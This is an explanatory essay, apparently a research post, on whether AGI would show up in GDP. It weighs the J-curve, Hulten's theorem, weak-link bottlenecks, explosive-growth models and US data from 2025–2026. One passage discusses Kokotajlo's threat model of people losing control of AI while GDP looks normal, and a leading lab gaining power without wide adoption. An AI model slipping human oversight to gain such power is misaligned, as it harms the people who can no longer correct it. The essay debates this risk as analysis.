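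A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, so the layout stayed much the same and they gained little.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one part of the factory without stopping the rest. But most owners already had working factories, and it didn't pay to knock them down. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new factories designed for electric power.

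David and Wright warn against crediting electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and American laws of the early 1920s kept it from resuming. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer in their jobs.

Even this surge looked much smaller in the national figures. Total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing but by only 22%, or about 2% a year, across the private economy. Someone waiting for a dramatic change in national growth could have missed how much factories had changed.

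### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also miss some of the progress that firms make while they reorganise. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this reorganisation as a form of investment. A firm that adopts AI may have to redesign jobs, train staff and write new procedures, all of which create something valuable that national accounts record poorly. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms reorganise. Later, the new procedures raise output, and measured productivity grows too fast because statisticians count the extra output but not the investment behind it. On a graph, the error first dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

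Imagine a firm with 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around AI. From the third year, all 100 workers make goods again, and each makes $110,000 worth a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
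| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11 million | $0 | $11 million |

Recorded output per worker falls by 10% in the first year, stays flat in the second, and rises by 22% in the third. If we include the unrecorded investment, output per worker never falls, and it rises by only 10% in the third year.

Reorganising lowers recorded growth in the first year, but if the same number of people are doing it in the second year, it doesn't lower growth again. Unrecorded investment has to keep increasing to keep hiding growth. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the United States, hiding three percentage points of growth a year would take an extra $900 billion of unrecorded investment in the first year and another $900 billion on top of that in the second. The J-curve could therefore hide an enormous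 benefit from AI only briefly, though it could easily hide a modest one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate unrecorded investment from share prices. If investors consistently value firms at several dollars for every dollar spent on software, the firms probably own something valuable that isn't in their accounts. In a bubble, though, inflated share prices could make this method overestimate unrecorded investment.

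After correcting for software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The corrected measure therefore grew only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official one between those dates. They found small but growing effects from AI, which could be much larger now because the study long predates today's AI spending. Messer also cites a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper as confirming the J-curve among early industrial users of AI.

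### Would wages show it sooner?

A powerful technology may not show up in wages any sooner than in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention "Engels' Pause", a period of about half a century during the British industrial revolution when wages stagnated while industry advanced. Anyone who judged the steam engine by wages in that period could have concluded that it didn't matter much.

Wages can also change for other reasons. American industrial wages rose sharply around 1920, just as electricity was transforming factories, but David and Wright mainly credit the end of mass immigration. If wages for office work fell after AGI arrived, we would have to rule out other causes. We would also have to look at particular occupations, because a fall in translators' pay could easily be too small to notice in a national average.

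### Three conclusions from the same delay

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the delay that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked and whose use changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to take decades to affect the economy. They think businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced AGI. They expect the effects to be gradual even if AI keeps improving quickly.

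The economist Tyler Cowen is more willing to say that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. He also expects AI to raise growth slowly, which is consistent because he doesn't define AGI by growth. But unless you share his standard, o3 is a poor example of AGI arriving without an economic boom. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a much better version of o3 couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training. Patel's complaint that people use slow adoption to excuse missing abilities seems fair here.

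Kokotajlo concludes that people could lose control of AI while GDP still looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this confuses an AI system's capability with its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have strong reasons not to use it without adequate oversight.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever system is automatically a powerful one, but a system can gain power without spreading through the economy. An AI company could use it for research, or a government could put it in charge of something important, while most firms were still deciding whether to buy it. Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals wouldn't prevent this. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the few organisations with the best AI would be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. People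 might also use a fully obedient AI to do harm, so keeping control of it wouldn't remove every danger on Kokotajlo's list.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They think self-improvement could have some sudden effects even if AI spreads slowly, and they want early warning systems for it.

### Could AI install itself?

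People had to work out by trial and error how to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI that could do most cognitive work could do much of the reorganising itself or, as Byrnes argues, start a rival firm. A new firm doesn't have to undo old habits, and the productivity surge of the 1920s came partly from new factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more capable AI would remove the barriers to adoption, because many of them lie outside the technology. They are probably right about some of the delay. Suppose adoption takes six years of planning, software and training, plus four years of permits, construction and getting people to agree. If AI did the planning, software and training instantly, adoption would still take four years. That is long enough for the dangers Kokotajlo describes, but much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

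Some evidence suggests that installing AI is getting easier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper that large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. Computers also spread faster than dynamos had, though David (1990) cited an estimate that only 10% of the world's businesses used them. Messer, whose company sells AI to businesses, says he sees firms fix problems in weeks instead of years. He expects AI to show up in productivity in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. But he has a commercial interest in optimism, and two earlier technologies are too few to establish a trend.

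Other evidence points the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the systems that recommend posts on social media use increasingly general AI, but can still need around a million lines of code for the parts AI doesn't handle. This example is weaker now, because writing code has become one of the things AI does best. Their point about unwritten knowledge, which Mollick also makes, remains more convincing. They add that firms may not want to share private data with an AI company.

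OpenAI's engineers at John Deere are also evidence that, in 2025, AI couldn't yet do all the work of installing itself. If the number of engineers needed per customer fell sharply while customers took on harder uses of AI, that would suggest the delay was getting shorter, perhaps years before GDP data could confirm it.

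## How much would GDP rise if machines could do most work?

Slow adoption is only one reason why very capable AI might barely show in GDP. Economists also disagree about how much output would rise if every firm already used AI wherever it saved money. Their estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to an economy that doubles every year, depending mostly on the work that machines still can't do.

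### Hulten's theorem

The lowest estimates use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, then:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ those tasks' share of all costs × the saving on them

If paperwork makes up 10% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, productivity rises by about 3%. For every $100 of costs, $3 worth of people and machines can now do something else. The gain is the same whether AI replaces the clerk or helps her work faster, as long as it saves the same amount.

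Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of work, weighted by pay.
- Within ten years, it would be worth using for about 23% of that work.
- It would cut the labour cost of each task by about 27%.
- Labour makes up about 53% of what these tasks cost.

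The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53, or about 0.0066. The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives this figure, 0.66% over ten years, as an upper limit.

The first three numbers are out of date. The 20% comes from ratings of what 2023 language models could help with. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of using a language model in 2026. The 27% is an average from two early experiments, one on writing tasks and one with customer-support staff.

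If firms use AI for everything it can do, the 23% becomes 100% and the gain rises to about 2.9%. If AI can also help with all cognitive work, which employs about 62% of American workers by Korinek and colleagues' count, the gain is about 8.9%. If AI also cuts labour costs by 80% instead of 27%, the gain is about 26%.

Researchers at Anthropic estimate that existing models could raise total factor productivity by 1.1% a year if they spread fully within a decade, according to TIME. Over the decade, that adds up to about 17 times Acemoglu's figure. The estimate is based on conversations with the company's model, Claude, in which AI appeared to make people about five times as productive at the tasks they brought to it. Korinek and colleagues, who include a co-author of the Anthropic study, assume a productivity gain of only 35–57% for the AI of mid-2026, based on field trials and the experience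 of leading firms.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a different objection, that Acemoglu leaves out the most important effects, such as faster research. If AI helped scientists invent things, productivity could keep rising after firms finished cutting the cost of today's tasks. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds surprisingly little by 2030, because new ideas take decades to build up and research still needs physical work. But their model doesn't include the effect of better research on AI itself, so they think their figure is probably too low.

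Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for fairly small changes, because it uses each task's share of costs before AI arrives. When a task becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further cuts in its cost then add less to GDP.

### Weak links

Software spending is about 2% of the American economy. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks how much the economy would grow if all software became free. Firms would use far more of it, but they would still need buildings, trucks, staff and other inputs, which would limit how much more they could produce.

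Economists call an activity a weak link if it is necessary but stays slow or costly, and so limits total output. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one thing becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it.

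Suppose machines can do half the economy's work, and the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5. If total output starts at 1, then:

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/A)

Here Y is output and A is productivity in the half of the work that machines can do. If A rises tenfold, output rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or 1.82. If A rises without limit, output only approaches 2. A doubling over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinarily fast for a rich country but still far below 10%.

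The ceiling disappears if machines can do the other half of the work too.

| Productivity in the first half | Output if the other half doesn't improve | Output if the other half doubles its productivity | Output if the other half improves equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.92 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |

A tenfold rise in output over 20 years means growth of about 12% a year, and a hundredfold rise means about 26%. So the same improvement in the first half can lead to modest or explosive growth, depending on what happens in the second half.

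The size of the weak link also matters. If machines do 90% of the work at almost no cost and the other 10% doesn't improve, output can rise at most tenfold. If only 1% doesn't improve, the limit is a hundredfold. "Most work" is therefore too vague for a forecast, because an AI that does 60% of the work and one that does 99% would have very different effects.

The formula also assumes that people and machines stay in the half where they started. If they can move freely to the half that AI doesn't improve, a tenfold gain raises output to 2.3 times its starting level, and the ceiling is 4 times instead of 2. A fourfold rise over 20 years would add about 7% a year. It would require people such as lawyers to move into building houses and caring for the elderly, which is possible over 20 years but much harder over three.

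One popular version of the argument, the Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), gets the arithmetic slightly wrong. It claims that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about a fifth of the economy, would raise output by only 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, output would rise by about 11%. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, and says that writing 100 times as fast might only double its size, which matches the 1.98 in the table.

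Nobody knows the true elasticity. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, but they cite estimates both below and above 1. At an elasticity of 1, the ceiling disappears, and a hundredfold gain in half the economy would raise output tenfold.

The other unknown is how fast the weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that people have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, though they call their measurement "heroic" because they relied on an AI research tool. At that pace, halving the remaining tasks would take 34 years. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their paper implies a gain in output of only 4% by 2040, and any growth explosion might not become visible until the 22nd century. People who expect AGI within five years won't accept the historical 2% rate as a forecast.

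### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues combine weak links, adoption and investment in one model of the American economy. They give no probabilities for their three scenarios, which run to the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
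| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity does, because firms buy more machines and data centres as these become more useful. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13% higher and the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI. Hulten's theorem covers only the productivity gain.

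Even in the extreme scenario, robotics doesn't advance rapidly and AI does only about half of the work that cognitive workers did in 2025. So double-digit growth doesn't require machines that can do everything. But the 15.4% growth rate is for a single year in which AI is spreading and improving very quickly. If AI later took over all the cognitive work it could and stopped improving, growth would fall, although people would stay richer.

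The average wage rises by 9.7% in this scenario, but cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI and everyone else earns 33.6% more. The work of people such as builders and nurses becomes more valuable because it now limits how much the economy can produce.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technology. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still cited the extreme scenario's result in October 2026, when he told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* points out that this isn't a prediction, and Clark granted that it sounded far-fetched.

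### Why Moll and Imas expect less than 10%

Despite their optimism about AI's abilities, Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They don't claim that economics rules out a growth explosion, which a standard textbook model easily produces if machines can replace workers. Extra machines normally become less useful when there aren't enough people to run them, but machines that run themselves don't have this problem.

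They argue that several things would all have to happen for double-digit growth to arrive so soon:

- Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, human contact or scarce materials.
- Somebody would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest enough to produce it.
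- AI would have to avoid causing cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- AI would have to automate research and make technology improve explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link argument again. If machines make most goods almost free and people spend the savings on housing in good locations, total output can't grow much faster than the supply of that housing.

The last condition, faster research, is harder to defend as a requirement. Korinek and colleagues get 15% growth for a year with almost no help from it. Faster research matters more over a longer period, because growth from replacing workers slows once few are left to replace, unless the economy can keep building productive machines.

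Moll has also bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) states that his side wins unless American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession isn't enough. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, Moll's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is below 20%. Moll and Imas call double-digit growth "extremely unlikely", but someone much less confident could reasonably take the same side of the bet. Moll could also win the bet despite being wrong about the economy, for example if growth ran at 12% a year.

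Other forecasters mostly agree with him. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, successful forecasters and members of the public how fast GDP would grow if AI advanced rapidly by 2030. Only the AI specialists expected more than 4% a year, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*. The specialists know more about AI but also have more reason to promote it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their forecast.

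### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. They reason that an economy with twice as many workers and machines can make about twice as much. But the additional people also come up with ideas that everyone can use, so output more than doubles.

For much of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more chips and have more AI workers the next year.

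A simple formula shows how fast such an economy could grow if machines did all the work:

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose people invest 30% of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 10% of the machines wear out annually. Growth is then 20% a year (0.3 × 1 − 0.1). If each dollar of machines produces only 50 cents, growth is 5%. So complete automation leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce.

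Erdil and Besiroglu add that rapid automation would itself cause a burst of output, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario. They consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth. Explosive growth may still be unlikely even if none of these objections rules it out.

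GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that explosive growth might not need full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth passes 30% when machines do about 50–70% of tasks. The model includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6, and making their effect much stronger usually doesn't prevent a huge acceleration. But Epoch AI calls the speed of the results far too aggressive to be plausible.

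### An economy that grows with computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers, including physical work done through computer-controlled machines. This requires more than matching people at most desk work.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work must expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price rises without limit. Examples may include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. "Accessory" work, such as crafts or fine dining, can stay the same size without holding back the rest of the economy. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and leave some accessory work entirely to people.

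Output then depends on a sum:

Y = A × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. People still add to output, but the economy no longer needs them in order to grow.

Suppose computers and people each contribute 100 units of output, and computing power grows by 50% a year. Total output rises 25% in the first year, from 200 to 250, and 30% in the second, to 325. As computers produce more of the total, growth approaches 50% a year and workers' share of income approaches zero. Wages stop rising, because nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work with a computer.

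This result applies to the long run, and growth might not take off as soon as AGI arrived. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. If AGI needed as much computing as a brain, the world's computers could run only 1,000 to 100,000 artificial workers. Many more data centres have been built since those estimates, and AI may need less computing than a brain. Still, people could know how to build AGI before they had enough computers to transform the economy with it.

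Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given, but someone has to build the power stations and chip factories. If that work needs scarce people, land or permits, computing power can't keep growing at 50% a year, and neither can the economy.

### What divides the two sides

Restrepo gets rapid growth by assuming that machines can eventually do all the bottleneck work. Erdil and Besiroglu's case also depends on AI being able to replace labour broadly. Moll and Imas get slower growth because they doubt that machines will do all the bottleneck work within 15 years. They mainly disagree about whether some work that people keep paying for will stay scarce after AI has automated the rest.

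In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that growth can stay steady even as automation becomes almost complete, because people spend more and more on whatever has not been automated.

They also disagree about timing, though less than the headlines suggest. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel asked Erdil when AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Erdil guessed around 2045. Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. According to the interview's subtitle, the economy would then double every year. Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy in 2080 or 2100, so growth could stay at 5% until 2041 and then accelerate sharply without proving either pair wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the outcome, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

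What people will want to buy is the hardest part to predict. In a separate interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. If people feel the same way about doctors and teachers, human work could remain a large share of spending. But when buyers learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, so the preference may be weaker for things people make in bulk.

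In the same interview, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. The economist knows only horses, yogurt, yurts and singers, and so might expect people to get all the yogurt they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers stayed a tiny part of the economy. Trammell expects something similar to happen again, but he isn't certain.

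The history of computing supports both of them. The number of transistors has grown enormously while computing's share of spending has fallen, which suggests that people run out of valuable uses for a product as it becomes cheap. Yet Patel points out that renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs more than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are better. AI seems to have created valuable new uses for computing faster than companies could build chips.

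### What GDP misses

GDP might also understate what AI does for people. It counts services mainly by what buyers pay for them. If someone stops paying a lawyer $300 for advice and gets equally good advice free from a chatbot, $300 of spending on legal advice disappears from GDP. GDP doesn't count the free advice, even if the person spends the $300 on something else. Ideally, statisticians would record the change as a fall in the price of legal advice, but they may treat the chatbot and the lawyer as different products.

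New goods cause a similar problem. Statisticians measure a price change by comparing the price of the same product on two dates, which they can't do if the product didn't exist on the first date. If a company invents a cure for dementia and sells it for $1,000, GDP includes the $1,000, but not the much larger sum that many families would have paid.

These omissions could matter a great deal to people and still be too small to hide a growth explosion. Like the unrecorded investment in the J-curve, uncounted benefits would have to keep increasing to keep hiding growth. To hide seven percentage points of annual growth in a $30 trillion economy, they would have to rise by $2.1 trillion in the first year alone, or roughly $16,000 per American household.

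The third problem is how statisticians add up different goods. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP could look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. GDP calculated at the prices after the jump would mostly reflect goods that stayed expensive, such as paintings by the old masters, because the things AI had made cheap would get little weight.

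Suppose the economy in the earlier weak-link example makes 50 units of each of two goods, both priced at $1, and AI raises production of the first to 500 units. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first good's price falls to about 1 cent if the second still costs $1.

- At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $550, or by 450%.
- At the new prices, it rises from $50.50 to $55, or by about 9%.
- If statisticians update the prices continually while production rises, the increase is about 82%.

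American statisticians compare each year with the next using both years' prices, so they would measure a rise close to 82% if the change took many years, and about 145% if it all happened in one year. Wentworth is therefore right that GDP gives less and less weight to what becomes cheap, but GDP would not rise smoothly if a sudden jump affected half the economy.

He would rather use old prices to judge how strange the future will look to people today. But at 1960 prices, the computing power in one modern phone would cost more than the whole American economy produced that year, and owning a phone doesn't make anyone feel that rich.

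The 82% figure is reasonable as a measure of economic value, because someone who already has plenty of the first good gets little benefit from the 500th unit. But it doesn't measure capability, since machines in this example became ten times as productive at half of all work and GDP less than doubled. Trammell's doubts about comparing GDP across possible futures apply here too, because two futures with equally capable AI could have very different GDP if people wanted to buy different things.

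### Is 10% growth a sign of AGI?

Growth of 10% is neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of AGI, if AGI means AI that matches people at most cognitive work.

Even if every firm was eager to use AGI, growth could stay well below 10% because many tasks that AGI didn't speed up could still limit output. It might write a perfect plan for a hospital while builders took as long as ever to put up the walls. It might also need more computing power than anyone had.

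Rapid GDP growth isn't sufficient evidence of AGI because it can have other causes. Besiroglu notes in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has happened many times when poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved valuable assets there.

Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth avoids this problem because it applies to the whole world, which has no richer economy to catch up with. But meeting it wouldn't prove that AI matched people at most cognitive work, because robots and AI with narrower skills might produce the same growth.

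Slow growth is better evidence against stronger claims. If someone claimed that machines could cheaply do all necessary work, including physical work, and that firms were using them everywhere, several years of 3% growth would be a very good reason not to believe it.

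## What can the data of 2025 and 2026 rule out?

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4% in the third. These rates are far from explosive growth, but economic data might still show smaller effects of AI. The United States has the best data, which cover most of the steps between a firm's first use of AI and a rise in national output.

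### How many firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau sends a survey every two weeks to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share recently averaged 40.7%.

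The Bureau's figures from before November 2025 are much lower, but they come from a narrower question. The Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and in September 2025 between 7% and 13% said yes, depending on their size. It now asks about use in any business function. A bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write job adverts counts under the new question but probably didn't under the old one, so the jump between the two series shouldn't be read as a boom in AI use.

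A count of firms also gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a national bank. A Census working paper found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article written with AI assistance. Other surveys find that 58–78% of firms use AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in wording, samples and weighting in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026).

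Surveys of workers are more useful, because some measure how much people use AI. The economist Alex Bick and colleagues estimated that 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, ten percentage points more than the year before. But only 13% of working-age adults used it every day. It was involved in 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025, according to an Economist article republished by Mint in February 2026. The share of workers who use AI includes people whose use is so light that their employers are unlikely to notice a difference, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a week.

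### What do firms get out of it?

In experiments, AI often saves people a lot of time. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT cut the time writing tasks took by nearly 40%. A study of consultants found that AI made them 12–25% more productive on realistic work. A broader review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, also described in Mint, puts the average gain in real workplaces at 15–30%.

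Executives have noticed much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

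A finance director may not know that the marketing team now finishes its newsletter sooner, and she might round a gain of half a percent to zero. But she would be unlikely to miss AI doing a third of the firm's work.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. Their employees thought AI would increase employment by 0.5%.

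*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of American executives, reported slightly more positive results. It found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them, so self-reported productivity gains deserve some suspicion.

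The gains Baslandze and colleagues found seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This may be why firms can benefit from AI without shedding many workers. It also makes the firm-level figures harder to add up into a national total. If a furniture shop uses an AI-written advertising campaign to win 100 customers from a competitor, its sales per employee rise, but the country hasn't made any more furniture.

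### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of AI in the jobs data is among young workers. Carollo and colleagues cite a study of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can help with many tasks. After large language models came out, employment in this group fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in occupations less exposed to AI. 金融界 reports that other studies reach similar conclusions. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off.

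AI could plausibly hurt beginners first, because they tend to do simpler, more standardised tasks, while experienced staff know things about the firm that AI can't easily replace.

Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation rules out causes that affect both groups equally, such as a fall in demand for software, but not causes that hurt beginners more. Firms worried about the economy usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. I still count the 16% as evidence that AI affects hiring, but some of it may have other causes.

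Even if AI caused the entire fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, the effect on total employment could be tiny. If these workers make up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about 0.3%, or by less if some of them find other jobs. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

Firms' own accounts also suggest small effects. In the Census working paper, only 2% reported that AI had reduced their number of jobs. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. Among those using AI, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added staff, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These business owners chose to take a course, so they aren't typical, but one might expect such keen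 users to be ahead of everyone else.

Pay is harder to interpret. Real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as productivity. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). You would expect this if AI were replacing workers, but higher profit margins would also lower the share, which had been falling for years before ChatGPT was released.

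### Building AI is different from using it

Building a data centre raises GDP that year even if its computers never do anything useful, so a country can get a lot of economic growth from AI that nobody uses. The construction is evidence that investors expect people to want AI, but not that AI has made accountants or nurses more productive.

American companies' investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, Rainey reports. Carollo and colleagues project, from plans announced by May 2026, that investment related to data centres will exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or more than 2% of GDP.

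Much of this money leaves the country, because American data centres use a lot of imported equipment, especially chips. GDP includes only what a country produces itself, so statisticians add up all the spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and half goes on chips from Taiwan, the calculation is:

$1 billion of investment − $0.5 billion of imports = $0.5 billion of GDP

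The chips add $500 million to investment and subtract $500 million as imports. Carollo and colleagues estimate that the real proportion is close to one half.

Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP growth are too high if they don't subtract imports. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that spending on data centres and related investments accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But Mint notes that such calculations don't deduct imported equipment. If half of the spending went on imports, the contribution was closer to 45%, which is still large.

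Some data-centre construction displaces other construction. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because data centres were displacing homes, according to Rainey. Without the data centres, some of the electricians who worked on them would have worked on homes.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending goes from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year and half of it goes to imports, it adds about half a point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth, even though companies are building as much as before.

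Prices may eventually help to distinguish the two effects, because building data centres makes their inputs more expensive, while using AI productively should make other things cheaper. So far only the price increases are visible. American consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues cannot yet see AI lowering prices by making firms more productive, 金融界 reports.

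### Did American productivity speed up?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. Days earlier, the government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). If fewer people had produced the same output, output per worker was higher. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its recent average of 1.4%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026).

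The Economist article estimated only 1.9% for the same year. The official averages for the whole year came out later and landed in between.

| Estimate of US productivity growth in 2025 | Average of 2025 against average of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 against last quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, February 2026 | about 1.9% | |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
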